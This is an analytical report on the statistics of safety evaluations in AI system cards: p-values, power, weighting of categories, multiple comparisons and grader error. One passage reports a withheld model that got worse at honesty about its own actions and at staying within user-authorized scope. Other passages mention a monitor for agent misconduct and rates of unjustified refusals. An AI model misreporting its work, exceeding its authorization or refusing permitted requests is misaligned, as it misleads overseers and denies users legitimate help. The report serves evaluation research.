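Researchers in other fields have long warned against treating such results as reassurance. The statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland titled a short 1995 article for doctors "Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". In *Saying 'no' with confidence*, a guide for biologists, Halsey (2025) explains that a conventional p-value can count against the null hypothesis but never in its favour.

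Researchers still make this mistake despite many such warnings. *Next steps after airing disagreement on a scientific issue with policy implications* cites a 2019 commentary in *Nature* that urged scientists never to conclude there is "no difference" merely because a p-value exceeds 0.05. It then discusses a laboratory study of virus infections in wild salmon, in which the researchers rejected all three of their hypotheses because the results were not statistically significant. Whether one of those viruses threatens wild salmon was already contentious, so the error could have affected policy.

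To show that a category has not become meaningfully worse, a company would have to state in advance how large a decline it would accept, and then show that the true decline is probably smaller.

### How many prompts would be enough?

When the older model has a perfect score on 53 prompts, OpenAI would mark a decline only if the new model failed at least six of them, a drop of 11.3 percentage points. It would not mark five failures, a drop of 9.4 points.

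If the new model's true failure rate on such prompts were 7.5%, it would reach the six or more failures out of 53 needed for significance about one time in five. The other four times, OpenAI would report a real decline of 7.5 points as not significant. Researchers often aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power), which here would require a true failure rate of about 14.5% (own calculation).

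Kübler and colleagues recommend testing only for declines, which halves the p-value whenever the new model did worse. Five failures would then be enough for an asterisk, and the chance of detecting the 7.5-point decline would rise from 20% to 37% (own calculation). Extremism would still have no asterisk, because its p-value would be 0.125.

More prompts help much more. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed:

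*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* / *δ*²

The first two numbers correspond to a 5% cutoff and 80% power. *δ* is the decline the test should detect, written as a fraction, and *V* measures how much the difference between the models varies from prompt to prompt. When each model answers each prompt once and each answer is either safe or unsafe, *V* equals the share of discordant prompts minus *δ*². The table applies the formula to a safety category (own calculation). The exact test needs slightly more prompts than the table shows.

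| True decline to detect | Prompts needed if 10% are discordant | Prompts needed if 20% are discordant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 70 | 150 |
| 5 points | 310 | 620 |
| 2 points | 2,000 | 3,900 |
| 1 point | 7,800 | 15,700 |

Detecting a decline half as large takes about four times as many prompts because *δ* is squared. Miller, who works at Anthropic, concludes from his own example that a new test should have at least 1,000 questions. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, a set of 38,377 documents can measure a difference to within about 0.35 points, while a set of 1,001 leaves an uncertainty of 1.2 to 2.4 points.

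Companies can also have the model answer each prompt several times. In another of Miller's examples, 198 questions are enough to reliably detect a difference of 13.2 points with one answer per question, and 7.5 points with ten. Each additional answer helps less, because repetition reduces the randomness in the model's answers but can't make up for a narrow choice of questions.

Bowyer and colleagues note that specialized tests with carefully checked answers are expensive to build, so they often have only tens or hundreds of items per task. A hard set can be more informative than its size suggests. Kübler and colleagues found that almost half the questions in one large test could be removed with little loss, because the model nearly always got them right or nearly always wrong. OpenAI's challenging prompts probably produce more discordant results than the easy ones they replaced, which makes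 each prompt more useful for detecting changes. But if a comparison produces only three discordant prompts, that is still too few to establish a change.

### Why sexual content has an asterisk and hate doesn't

The larger fall in hate can miss the significance cutoff while the smaller fall in sexual content passes it. This is because the test uses the number of prompts, and a percentage point can represent very different numbers of prompts in the two categories.

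The two hate scores are consistent with 5 and 9 failures in 52 prompts. Even if the new model failed every prompt that the old one failed, plus four others, the p-value would be 0.125. The sexual content scores are consistent with 14 and 19 failures in 98 prompts, but a net increase of five can't reach significance. Since the asterisk marks this decline as significant, the test must have used a different number of prompts. The next size that fits the scores is 175 prompts, with 25 and 34 failures. The sexual content score would then have nine extra failures, compared with four for hate, despite falling by fewer percentage points.

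The p-value also depends on the number of prompts on which the new model improved. In the table below, the net increase in failures is the same within each set, but the p-value rises as more prompts change in both directions (own calculation).

| Category and assumed set | Failures, old → new | Prompts that improved | Prompts that got worse | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, 52 prompts | 5 → 9 | 0 | 4 | 0.125 |
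| Hate, 104 prompts | 10 → 18 | 2 | 10 | 0.039 |
| Hate, 104 prompts | 10 → 18 | 3 | 11 | 0.057 |
| Sexual content, 175 prompts | 25 → 34 | 4 | 13 | 0.049 |
| Sexual content, 175 prompts | 25 → 34 | 5 | 14 | 0.064 |

With 104 hate prompts, one more improvement and one more failure would change whether the decline received an asterisk, but the two published scores would stay the same. A reader therefore can't reproduce the test from the scores, even if OpenAI reports them to more decimal places.

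With the older models included, the four scores in the hate row are possible together only if the set had at least 271 prompts. At that size, the failures would have risen from 26 to 47, and the p-value would be at most about 0.02, however much the failures overlapped. OpenAI should then have marked the decline, so at least one of the assumptions must be wrong for this row. OpenAI may have used several answers per prompt, a stricter cutoff, or slightly different prompts for different models. It had also just merged the harassment prompts into this category, which may have contributed to the mismatch.

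All four gore scores fit a set of 128 prompts, with 17 failures for GPT-5.3 Instant and 38 for GPT-5.5 Instant. That increase would be significant regardless of how many prompts both models failed, which agrees with OpenAI's asterisk (own calculation). The arithmetic is therefore consistent for gore and extremism, but it offers only a possible explanation for hate.

OpenAI could remove this uncertainty by reporting one line per category with the size of the gap, a confidence interval, the p-value and the number of questions. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents free software that produces such a line from a table of individual results.

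### One point on the image tests

The scores in all four image categories also fell, and OpenAI wrote that these "minor regressions have low statistical significance." The table has no asterisks. For erotic content, the decimals suggest stronger evidence of a decline than this wording implies.

In that category, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 1.000, GPT-5.5 Instant scored 0.990, and GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.999. If each model answers each prompt once, a score that rounds to 0.999 requires at least 667 prompts, since one failure in a smaller set would give 0.998 or less. With 667 prompts, GPT-5.5 Instant had seven failures and GPT-5.3 Instant had none, so the p-value for the difference is 2 × 0.5⁷ = 0.016. A larger set would mean more failures and an even smaller p-value (own calculation).

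On these assumptions, a one-point fall on the image test was significant, while a 5.7-point fall on the extremism prompts was not. The image result depends heavily on the assumption of one answer per prompt. If OpenAI had instead collected ten answers to each of 67 prompts, all seven unsafe answers could have come from a single prompt, and one discordant prompt is no evidence of a general decline. The inference would also fail if OpenAI had tested GPT-5.1 Instant on a larger set than the newer models. With a cutoff of 1% instead of 5%, the image result would not be significant either.

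The image test for self-harm is less clear. The scores of the three older models, 0.992, 0.991 and 0.993, are all possible only if the test had at least 737 prompts. With 737 prompts, failures would have risen from 5 to 13, which is significant only if the new model improved on at most two prompts (own calculation). "Low statistical significance" could be a fair description of a result this close to the threshold, but readers can't know unless OpenAI publishes the p-value.

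### When the prompts are not the same

OpenAI also found no significant change in emotional reliance, which it measured with long simulated conversations. The share of safe messages fell from 0.995 to 0.963, so the failure rate rose from 0.5% to 3.7%. OpenAI didn't say how it tested for significance. The McNemar test doesn't fit well because the simulated user reacts to what the model writes, so the two models' conversations soon diverge and their messages no longer form matching pairs.

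The messages within one conversation aren't independent either. A model that has encouraged an unhealthy attachment in one reply may well do so again in the next. If each conversation had 20 messages, 1,000 messages would come from only 50 conversations, and two that went badly throughout could produce nearly all of the 37 unsafe messages. For data like this, Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for similar results within a group. On one reading-comprehension test, he found the clustered error was three times as large as the ordinary one. A sevenfold rise in the failure rate can therefore be compatible with chance, but readers need the number of conversations to judge whether this one was.

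### Overlapping intervals

OpenAI used a different argument for its gender bias test, which compares the model's answers to users with typically male and typically female names. The score measures the difference in harmful stereotypes, so lower is better. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.0072 and GPT-5.5 Instant 0.0101, a rise of 40% (own calculation). OpenAI wrote that it had detected no statistically meaningful difference between the models "as their confidence intervals overlap."

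This reasoning is wrong, although the conclusion may be right. Two scores can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. The same is true of the margins of error in Anthropic's cards.

Waiting for two 95% intervals to separate before calling a difference significant is much stricter than the usual test. Under Miller's formulas, if each score has standard error SE, its interval extends 1.96 × SE on either side. Two intervals of equal width therefore just touch when the scores are 3.92 × SE apart. For independent samples, the standard error of the difference is √2 × SE, so the difference is 3.92/√2 = 2.77 standard errors from zero, compared with the usual cutoff of 1.96. This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006 (own calculation).

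The rule is even stricter in this case because the models answered the same set of more than 600 prompts. If their results on individual prompts had a correlation of 0.5, which is within the range of Miller's illustrative examples, the standard error of the difference would shrink to SE. If the two models' intervals just touched, the difference between them would then be 3.92 standard errors, with a p-value below 0.0001.

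OpenAI didn't publish the intervals, so readers can't check how far they overlapped. Intervals that didn't overlap would have been good evidence of a difference, but overlapping intervals don't show whether there is one. OpenAI could have answered that question by calculating the difference on each prompt and giving a confidence interval for the average difference.

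## How can an overall result hide declines in single categories?

OpenAI summed up results in 13 safety categories by calling the two GPT-5.1 models "comparable" to their predecessors. It published no overall score, but a plain average of the 13 scores is consistent with that description. For GPT-5.1 Thinking, the average went from 0.885 to 0.883, even though ten of the 13 scores fell, two rose and one stayed the same (own calculation).

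| Category | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.466 | 0.684 | +21.8 |
| Personal data | 0.966 | 1.000 | +3.4 |
| Extremism | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.0 |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.959 | 0.958 | −0.1 |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.865 | 0.860 | −0.5 |
| Sexual content | 0.906 | 0.895 | −1.1 |
| Violence | 0.946 | 0.930 | −1.6 |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 0.954 | 0.934 | −2.0 |
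| Emotional reliance | 0.812 | 0.785 | −2.7 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.979 | 0.950 | −2.9 |
| Hate | 0.883 | 0.839 | −4.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.953 | 0.901 | −5.2 |
| Harassment | 0.815 | 0.747 | −6.8 |

A 21.8-point gain in the mental health category offsets most of the declines in ten other categories, which total 27.3 points. Mental health had the most room to improve because the older model broke the policy in more than half of its answers there. Without that category, the average score falls from 0.920 for the older model to 0.900 for the newer one, which raises the average failure rate by a quarter, from 8% to 10% (own calculation).

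In its text, OpenAI named four of the ten declines: harassment, hate, sexual content and emotional reliance. It did not separately mention sexual content involving minors, where the failure rate more than doubled, from 4.7% to 9.9%. Perhaps it meant "disallowed sexual content" to include that category.

GPT-5.1 Instant's average score was 0.922, up from 0.910 for the October version of its predecessor, helped by gains of 0.091 each on harassment and hate. But its scores fell in the two categories that OpenAI had set out to improve in October. The mental health score fell from 0.944 to 0.883, which doubled the failure rate, and the emotional reliance score fell from 0.986 to 0.945, which nearly quadrupled the failure rate in that category (own calculation).

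OpenAI called both of these declines slight. In early trials with live users, it saw a small improvement on mental health and a decline on emotional reliance, though statistical confidence in each result was low. It promised to keep investigating both.

### The choice of weights

The plain average gives each of the 13 categories a weight of 7.7%. If mental health had a weight above 8.4%, the average for GPT-5.1 Thinking would rise instead of falling. The table shows how other reasonable weights would change the result (own calculation, using invented prompt counts).

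| Weighting | Change in the average, in points |
|---|---|
| Every category counts equally | −0.2 |
| Every prompt counts equally; 200 prompts for mental health, 100 for each other category | +1.4 |
| Every prompt counts equally; 50 prompts for mental health, 100 for each other category | −1.0 |
| Triple weight for violent illicit behaviour, sexual content involving minors and both self-harm rows | −1.1 |
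| The same, with triple weight for mental health and emotional reliance too | +0.6 |

Weighting by prompt count can give a category more weight just because a company happened to find more suitable conversations for it. Weighting by severity is closer to what readers care about, but it requires judgement. The last two rows show that the verdict can depend on whether a bad answer to someone with delusions counts as severe.

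OpenAI sometimes relies on an average without giving the weights. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.3 Instant performs "on average" above GPT-5.1 Instant and below GPT-5.2 Instant. But an equally weighted average of the eight categories in the main table puts it slightly below GPT-5.1 Instant, at 0.905 against 0.909. Five of the eight scores were lower, and the largest fall was 10.8 points, on graphic violence.

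The claim does hold if the average includes the three scores from long simulated conversations, which put GPT-5.3 Instant ahead by 0.921 to 0.899. It also holds if nonviolent illicit behaviour is weighted at 14% or more instead of an equal 12.5%, because that score rose by 26.5 points (own calculation). The overall ranking therefore depends on how the scores are weighted. OpenAI may have used either method, or another one.

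A company could also weight each category by how often its failures occur in ordinary use. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI forecast about the same overall rate of disallowed content as for GPT-5.5. That forecast included the rise in sexual content described earlier and a fall of roughly 40% in disallowed mental health answers, from 0.03% to 0.02% of conversation turns. This kind of total ignores severity, so a sexual paragraph counts as much as a harmful reply to someone in a crisis.

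For some decisions, OpenAI evidently doesn't let gains offset losses. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after it got worse in two areas, honesty about its own actions and staying within what the user had authorized. The model had improved on "laziness", meaning that it gave up less easily. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told CBS News in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that staying within scope trades off against avoiding laziness. Averaging scores for the two could therefore have hidden the decline, because the same change in behaviour would raise one score and lower the other.

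### How a large test dilutes a local decline

An overall score averages across categories, so it can hide a decline in one category as well as large differences between them. Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, tested each model on ten kinds of unsafe behaviour, with 25 prompts for each. One more unsafe answer therefore lowers a category score by four points but the model's overall score by only 0.4. The models' average score was 95.7% on misinformation and 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. Contreras works for Aymara, which makes the testing software and so has a commercial interest in low scores.

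Significance tests on the overall score can also hide a decline in one category. Suppose a new model fails six of the 25 misinformation prompts that the old model passed, and improves on none. The McNemar test used in the GPT-5.5 Instant card gives a p-value of 0.031 for that category. Suppose also that ten answers in the other nine categories got worse and ten got better. The overall test then compares 16 new failures with ten improvements, and its p-value is 0.33 (own calculation). It covers ten times as many prompts but does not detect the decline, because most of those prompts have nothing to do with misinformation.

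A category score is itself an average over easier and harder requests, so it can hide a large decline on the harder ones. The GPT-5.5 Instant card splits OpenAI's biological safety prompts into three sets. Compared with GPT-5.5 Thinking, the Instant model scored 0.7 points lower on prompts from real use, 3.6 points lower on easy synthetic prompts and 33.2 points lower on hard synthetic prompts, with 0.481 against 0.813 (own calculation). If nine-tenths of a combined set had come from real use and the rest had been split evenly between the two synthetic sets, the gap would have been only 2.5 points.

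OpenAI also broke down a small overall change in its health test for GPT-5.3 Instant. The score on criteria that doctors agreed on fell 0.5 points. But the model did 10.1 points worse at deciding when to ask for more information before sending someone to emergency care, and 4.4 points better at asking for missing information in general. OpenAI listed the changes of more than two points in each direction. The same format would suit the safety categories well.

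### Ten falls out of twelve

Small declines can also be more informative together than they are one by one. Suppose none of the ten falls for GPT-5.1 Thinking was significant. If each score was as likely to rise as to fall, ten or more falls among the 12 scores that changed would still be unusual. A sign test calculates how unusual by treating each category as a coin toss and leaving out extremism, which didn't change:

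p = 2 × (66 + 12 + 1)/4,096 = 0.039

The three numbers in brackets count the ways to get exactly 10, 11 and 12 falls. The result is below the usual cutoff of 0.05, so the test suggests a general decline (own calculation).

The result is fragile because the sign test ignores the size of each change, so the 0.1-point fall on self-harm intent counts as much as the 6.8-point fall on harassment. If the self-harm intent score had risen by 0.1 points instead, there would have been nine falls and the p-value would have been 0.15.

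The categories also overlap. OpenAI later merged hate and harassment, and two rows cover self-harm. If each pair is counted as one category, eight out of ten categories declined, with a p-value of 0.11 (own calculation).

Even categories with entirely different prompts share a model and a grader, so their scores can fall together. If the new model writes longer answers, for example, many scores could fall because those answers contain more disallowed material or because the grader is more likely to flag them. The ten falls would then have a single cause, which might well be a real loss of safety, but the sign test would overstate the evidence for it by counting them as ten independent findings.

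Another problem is that this example was an obvious one to pick once the scores were public, since anyone who looks through enough cards will find a table in which most scores fell. The choice of tables matters a lot in the August 2026 card. GPT-5.6 Sol scored below its baseline on 13 of the 15 measures in the main, image and long-conversation tables, which gives a p-value of 0.007. But OpenAI also introduced a table for users under 18, where five of six scores rose. Including that table brings the count to 14 falls out of 21 and the p-value to 0.19 (own calculation).

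The GPT-5.5 Instant card reports the same 15 measures, and again 13 fell. OpenAI had marked two of these declines, in gore and sexual content, as significant. Of the other 13 measures, 11 fell (p = 0.022, own calculation). Self-harm appears three times in this count, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests.

### Pooled and hierarchical analysis

A sign test is useful mainly because readers can run it using only the published scores. OpenAI has the individual results and could run a better test. The simplest option is to pool the prompts from all categories and run one McNemar test. Suppose that in each of ten categories the new model fails three prompts that the old one passed and passes one that the old one failed. Each category alone has a p-value of 0.63, which is no evidence of a decline. Pooled, the categories have 30 new failures and ten improvements, and the p-value is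 0.002 (own calculation).

Pooling takes into account how many prompts changed as well as the direction of the change, so a fall of 0.1 points counts less than a fall of 6.8 points. But a large gain in one category can still cancel losses in others, as the gain in mental health did in the average for GPT-5.1 Thinking.

A hierarchical analysis avoids the choice between one overall result and many separate ones. It estimates the average change, how much the true changes differ between categories, and the change in each category. A category with few prompts borrows more information from the others. In a simple version, the estimate for one category is

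*w* × (its own observed change) + (1 − *w*) × (the average change)

where *w* = *τ*²/(*τ*² + *s*²). Here *s* is the standard error of the category's observed change, and *τ* is the typical distance between a category's true change and the average. When a category has many prompts, *s* is small, *w* is close to 1, and the estimate stays close to the observed change.

For example, the extremism score for GPT-5.5 Instant fell by 5.7 points, with a standard error of about 3.2 if the set had 53 prompts. Suppose *τ* is three points, so that *w* is 0.47. If the categories had shown no change on average, the best estimate for extremism would be a fall of 2.7 points. But the eight text categories fell by 4.4 points on average, so the best estimate is a fall of 5.0 points (own calculation). The results in the other categories make it more plausible that the decline in extremism is real.

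The formula relies on a bell-curve approximation that is poor when there are only three failures, so a proper analysis would model the counts directly. Eight categories are also too few to estimate *τ* precisely. The method pulls unusual results toward the average and could understate a severe decline in one category, so OpenAI would need to print the unadjusted changes beside the estimates.

### Too many alarms, or too few

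Testing many categories separately creates the opposite risk, which is that a perfectly safe model fails somewhere by chance. If a company runs nine independent tests with a 5% cutoff, as it might for the nine categories in the GPT-5.5 card, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁹ = 0.37

About half of these alarms would be false improvements, so the chance of at least one false decline is 20%. Both figures are upper estimates for an exact test on small sets, because some categories have too few discordant prompts to trigger an alarm. If the categories tend to rise and fall together, false alarms will cluster in fewer releases (own calculation).

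In its forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI disclosed that it used a 10% significance cutoff "without correcting for multiple comparisons". It found two significant changes, a rise in sexual content and a fall in disallowed mental health answers. If none of the ten categories had really changed, this cutoff would still produce one false alarm on average, with a 65% chance of at least one if the tests were independent (own calculation), so either finding could be due to chance. A loose cutoff is still sensible for a first screening, where missing a real decline is worse than checking a false one.

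The best-known remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cutoff by the number of tests. For eight categories, the cutoff falls from 0.05 to 0.00625. If the new model fails every prompt on which the two models' results differ, a statistically significant decline then requires nine such failures instead of six, because 2 × 0.5⁸ is 0.0078 and 2 × 0.5⁹ is 0.0039. If the older model passed all 53 prompts in a set, the smallest decline that could be marked with an asterisk would grow from 11.3 points to 17.0.

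Real declines would be much easier to miss. If the new model's true failure rate on those prompts were 14.5%, the chance of detecting the decline would drop from 80% to 36%. If the rate were 7.5%, the chance would drop from 20% to less than 2%.

The correction might also have removed one of the two asterisks in the GPT-5.5 Instant card. If the sexual content set had 175 prompts, the decline in that category would stay significant only if the new model had improved on none of them (own calculation).

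A strict correction for multiple comparisons makes it harder for researchers in most sciences to announce a discovery, but in a system card it would make it easier for the company to report that nothing had got significantly worse. It is better to screen every category with the ordinary cutoff and then retest the flagged ones on new prompts. If the model is no worse in a flagged category, the retest would show a second false decline at most one time in 40, and the extra prompts would help to detect real declines.

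### Drift across several releases

In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, as in the later August 2026 card, a category declined over several releases but OpenAI tested only the last step. The GPT-5.5 Instant card gives scores for four successive Instant models. The two right-hand columns and the averages are this report's calculations.

| Category | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.5 | Last step, in points | Since GPT-5.1, in points |
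|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.845 | 0.810 | −3.5 | −11.4 |
| Sexual content | 0.932 | 0.940 | 0.857 | 0.806 | −5.1 | −12.6 |
| Hate | 0.923 | 0.852 | 0.904 | 0.827 | −7.7 | −9.6 |
| Gore | 0.844 | 0.766 | 0.867 | 0.703 | −16.4 | −14.1 |
| Self-harm | 0.836 | 0.936 | 0.884 | 0.878 | −0.6 | +4.2 |
| Average of all eight text categories | 0.911 | 0.911 | 0.901 | 0.857 | −4.4 | −5.4 |

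The safety score for sexual content involving minors fell at every step. The last fall, of 3.5 points, was not statistically significant, but over all three steps the failure rate rose by 11.4 points, from 7.6% to 19.0%. Detecting a 3.5-point fall would take roughly ten times as many prompts as detecting an 11.4-point fall, if the share of prompts on which the two models' results differed were similar in both comparisons (own calculation). OpenAI had results for all four models and could have run the same test between the first and the last.

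The steady fall across the four models is weaker evidence of a real decline than it looks, because four equally safe models would score in descending order by chance one time in 24. With eight independent categories, this would happen in at least one category 29% of the time (own calculation). The size of the total fall is stronger evidence, as is the similar fall in ordinary sexual content.

An average can hide changes in individual categories. In the first two columns, the average stayed at 0.911 from GPT-5.1 Instant to GPT-5.2 Instant, while the self-harm score improved by ten points and the hate and gore scores each fell by more than seven.

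A series like this has to come from a single table. GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.853 on nonviolent illicit behaviour in its own card, 0.656 in OpenAI's March 2026 card and 0.907 in the May card. A series built from different cards would have shown a sharp fall and then a recovery, though the model may hardly have changed.

Scores can also rise in one product line and fall in another. Among the larger reasoning models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card, the score for sexual content involving minors improved from 0.916 for GPT-5.1 Thinking to 0.973 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gore score fell after GPT-5.2 Thinking, from 0.877 to 0.831, then 0.800 and finally 0.708. OpenAI named gore as the exception in that card, after the last and largest of the three falls.

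## What besides chance can move a category's score?

A significance test accounts only for chance and treats every label as correct. If a grader wrongly marks 40 answers unsafe, the test counts them as failures, and adding more prompts of the same kind only makes the mistaken result look more certain.

### Translation requests in the hate score

GPT-5.5's hate score fell from 0.943 to 0.868, which OpenAI attributed to permitted translation requests. The grader apparently labelled the translations unsafe because they contained hateful text.

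Chance probably doesn't explain the decline. If each model answered each prompt once, the four hate scores in that table require at least 317 prompts. Failures would then have risen from 18 to 42, and the p-value would be below 0.01 however much the two sets of failures overlapped (own calculation). The same assumptions did not hold for the hate row in the GPT-5.5 Instant card, so this is only a rough guide. But it illustrates how a decline can be statistically significant and still come from a faulty test.

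OpenAI's explanation is plausible but incomplete. If both models answered the same prompts, a grader that wrongly flags translations should have flagged them for GPT-5.4 Thinking too. The translation requests can explain the fall only if the models handled them differently or the grader scored similar answers inconsistently. Perhaps GPT-5.4 Thinking refused some requests or softened the language, while GPT-5.5 translated faithfully. GPT-5.5 would then have scored lower because it was more useful. OpenAI doesn't report how GPT-5.4 Thinking answered.

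It also doesn't report how many of the failures were translations. GPT-5.5 failed on 13.2% of the hate prompts, 7.5 points more than its predecessor. If all of the older model's failures were genuine, 57% of GPT-5.5's failures would have to be permitted translations for the decline to disappear. If permitted translations also made up 2 points of the older model's 5.7% failure rate, the share needed for GPT-5.5 would be 72%, because correcting for them would raise the older model's score too (own calculation).

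Eleven days later, OpenAI published the card for GPT-5.5 Instant, in which the hate score again fell by more than seven points. That card doesn't mention translation requests, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI had repaired the grader, removed the prompts or left the test unchanged.

### How grader error changes a comparison

A grader can wrongly flag a safe answer (a false positive) or miss an unsafe one (a false negative). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard formula for the effect on a measured rate:

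*p* = *q*₁*θ* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − *θ*)

For a safety category, *θ* is the true failure rate and *p* is the rate the grader reports. The grader flags a share *q*₁ of unsafe answers and passes a share *q*₀ of safe ones.

A grader that makes errors at the same rates on both models tends to hide real declines, because the measured gap between the models is the true gap multiplied by (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1). If the grader flags 90% of unsafe answers and passes 95% of safe ones, a true rise in failures from 5% to 10% appears as a rise from 9.25% to 13.5%. The five-point decline is measured as 4.25 points, and the extra false alarms make it harder to detect (own calculation).

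A grader that makes more errors on one model than on the other can create an apparent decline where none exists. Suppose both models fail 5% of the time and the grader catches 90% of those failures. It passes 97% of the old model's safe answers but only 93% of the new model's, perhaps because the new model quotes more of the offensive text it is discussing. The measured failure rates would be 7.35% and 11.15%, a false decline of 3.8 points (own calculation). The errors could equally favour the new model and hide a real decline.

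When OpenAI estimated how often GPT-5.5 would make up facts in ordinary use, the rate appeared to rise. OpenAI suspected that its process for removing personal details from conversations was causing false positives, and that these might affect GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 Thinking differently.

Companies can correct for grader error if people label a sample of the same answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) warns that an apparent gain may come from the grader's mistakes, and provides software for the correction. The human labels give estimates of *q*₀ and *q*₁, and rearranging the formula gives the true rate:

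*θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1)/(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Comparing two models requires a labelled sample from each. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that comparing models is more fragile than scoring one, because the assumptions behind the correction may not hold equally well for both. In the example above, a company that measured the grader's accuracy only on the old model would get a corrected failure rate of 5% for that model and 9.4% for the new one. The correction would increase the false decline from 3.8 to 4.4 points (own calculation).

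### How often graders and people disagree

Several recent papers compare automated safety labels with human ones. Many use Cohen's kappa, which is 1 when two raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high, because two raters who call nearly everything safe will often agree by chance.

*EUDAIMONIA* (2026) reports one of the better results for agreement between a grader and people. Six people checked 90 examples of undesirable chatbot behaviour, and the grader agreed with them 86.7% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71. The people agreed with one another about as well. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests mental health counselling, the grader flagged more than nine in ten of the answers that experts considered harmful. Overall agreement was between 77.9% and 86.8%, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39.

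People also apply different standards when they label answers. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports labels from two people and a grader for the same 1,050 answers. All three agreed on 948, but one person marked 161 answers as harmful, the other marked 103, and the grader marked 163. The two people's counts give failure rates of 15.3% and 9.8% (own calculation). The difference between those rates is as large as many of the declines in OpenAI's tables, though it would matter much less if the same person labelled both models' answers.

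Agreement also varies by category. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of model safety in South Asian languages, a sample of human labels gave a kappa of 0.71 for harmful instructions, 0.66 for hate speech and 0.56 for ambiguous prompts. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found similar unevenness among automated graders. On one group of prompts, the grader Haiku often labelled answers unsafe that the others labelled safe. A grader that works well on sexual content therefore may not work equally well on hate.

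*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested graders on answers to jailbreak prompts, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers for every combination of model and attack. Accuracy depended heavily on which model had written the answers, which is the most worrying result for comparisons between models. Many graders also did little better than guessing. These were harsh conditions, and OpenAI's graders may do much better on its category tests. But a new model's style of answering can differ enough from the old one's to change the grader's error rate.

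A category's score could move when a new model replaces some outright refusals with partial help that stays within safe limits, because a grader may mislabel that help more often. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), a grader sorted answers by type, and a person checked 105 of them. The grader agreed on 18 of the 21 answers that the person called refusals, but on only five of the 27 that the person called safe help. A similar grader could make many more mistakes on the new model. Only one person checked the answers, so some of the disagreements may be that person's errors.

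Averages over many answers can be more reliable than individual labels. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026), which covers models that look up documents before answering, found only moderate agreement among automated graders. They flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of answers on average but showed broadly the same trends. This supports comparing two models with the same grader, even if its absolute failure rates are doubtful. The support is weaker for a small category in which three or four labels determine the result.

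OpenAI doesn't publish its graders' accuracy for the main safety categories, but the GPT-5.5 card does include a test of its monitor for coding agents. OpenAI ran the monitor ten times on each of 21 real transcripts that it had rated as serious misconduct, and the monitor gave a serious rating in 97.6% of the runs. On 63 borderline transcripts, the figure was 69%. Similar figures for hate or self-harm, reported separately for each model, would help readers judge how much of a decline could come from the grader.

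### Google's manual review

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) says the company expects its automated scores to vary, so human reviewers check flagged content for egregious or dangerous material. They found that losses were "overwhelmingly either a) false positives or b) not egregious."

The same sentence appears in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (all 2026). Some cards also put "non-egregious" beside a figure that got worse, as the *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* does for refusals of harmless requests. The table shows where four of these cards use the label. A rise means more violations or more unjustified refusals.

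| Model | Measure that got worse | Rise in percentage points | Labelled "non-egregious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Multilingual safety | 0.2 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Image safety | 3.1 | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Unjustified refusals | 3.7 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Unjustified refusals | 0.8 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Text safety | 1.17 | No |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Unjustified refusals | 0.84 | No |
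| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Multilingual safety | 5.4 | No |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Unjustified refusals | 1.1 | No |

Google doesn't define "egregious" in these cards. For a safety score, the label presumably means that none of the added violations was severe. An egregious refusal is harder to define. Google dropped the label from the August and September 2026 Flash cards and instead notes beside each figure whether lower or higher is better, which makes the direction much clearer. But the 5.4-point rise for Gemini 3.8 Flash has no severity label of its own, only the general sentence about losses. Google DeepMind describes it as a slight regression.

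That general sentence combines two different findings. A false positive is an answer that broke no policy, while a non-egregious failure is a real violation that reviewers considered less serious. The true rise would be about 1.1 points if false positives made up 80% of the 5.4-point rise, and about 4.3 points if they made up 20% (own calculation). Google's wording is consistent with both estimates, and the cards give no numbers for false positives or non-egregious failures.

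A model can become less safe even if reviewers find that the great majority of its flagged answers are false positives. Suppose the true failure rate doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%, and the grader flags 90% of unsafe answers and 2% of safe ones. In 10,000 answers, it would flag about 218 from the old model and 235 from the new one. False positives would make up 92% of the old model's flagged answers and 85% of the new model's, but the whole increase would come from real failures (own calculation).

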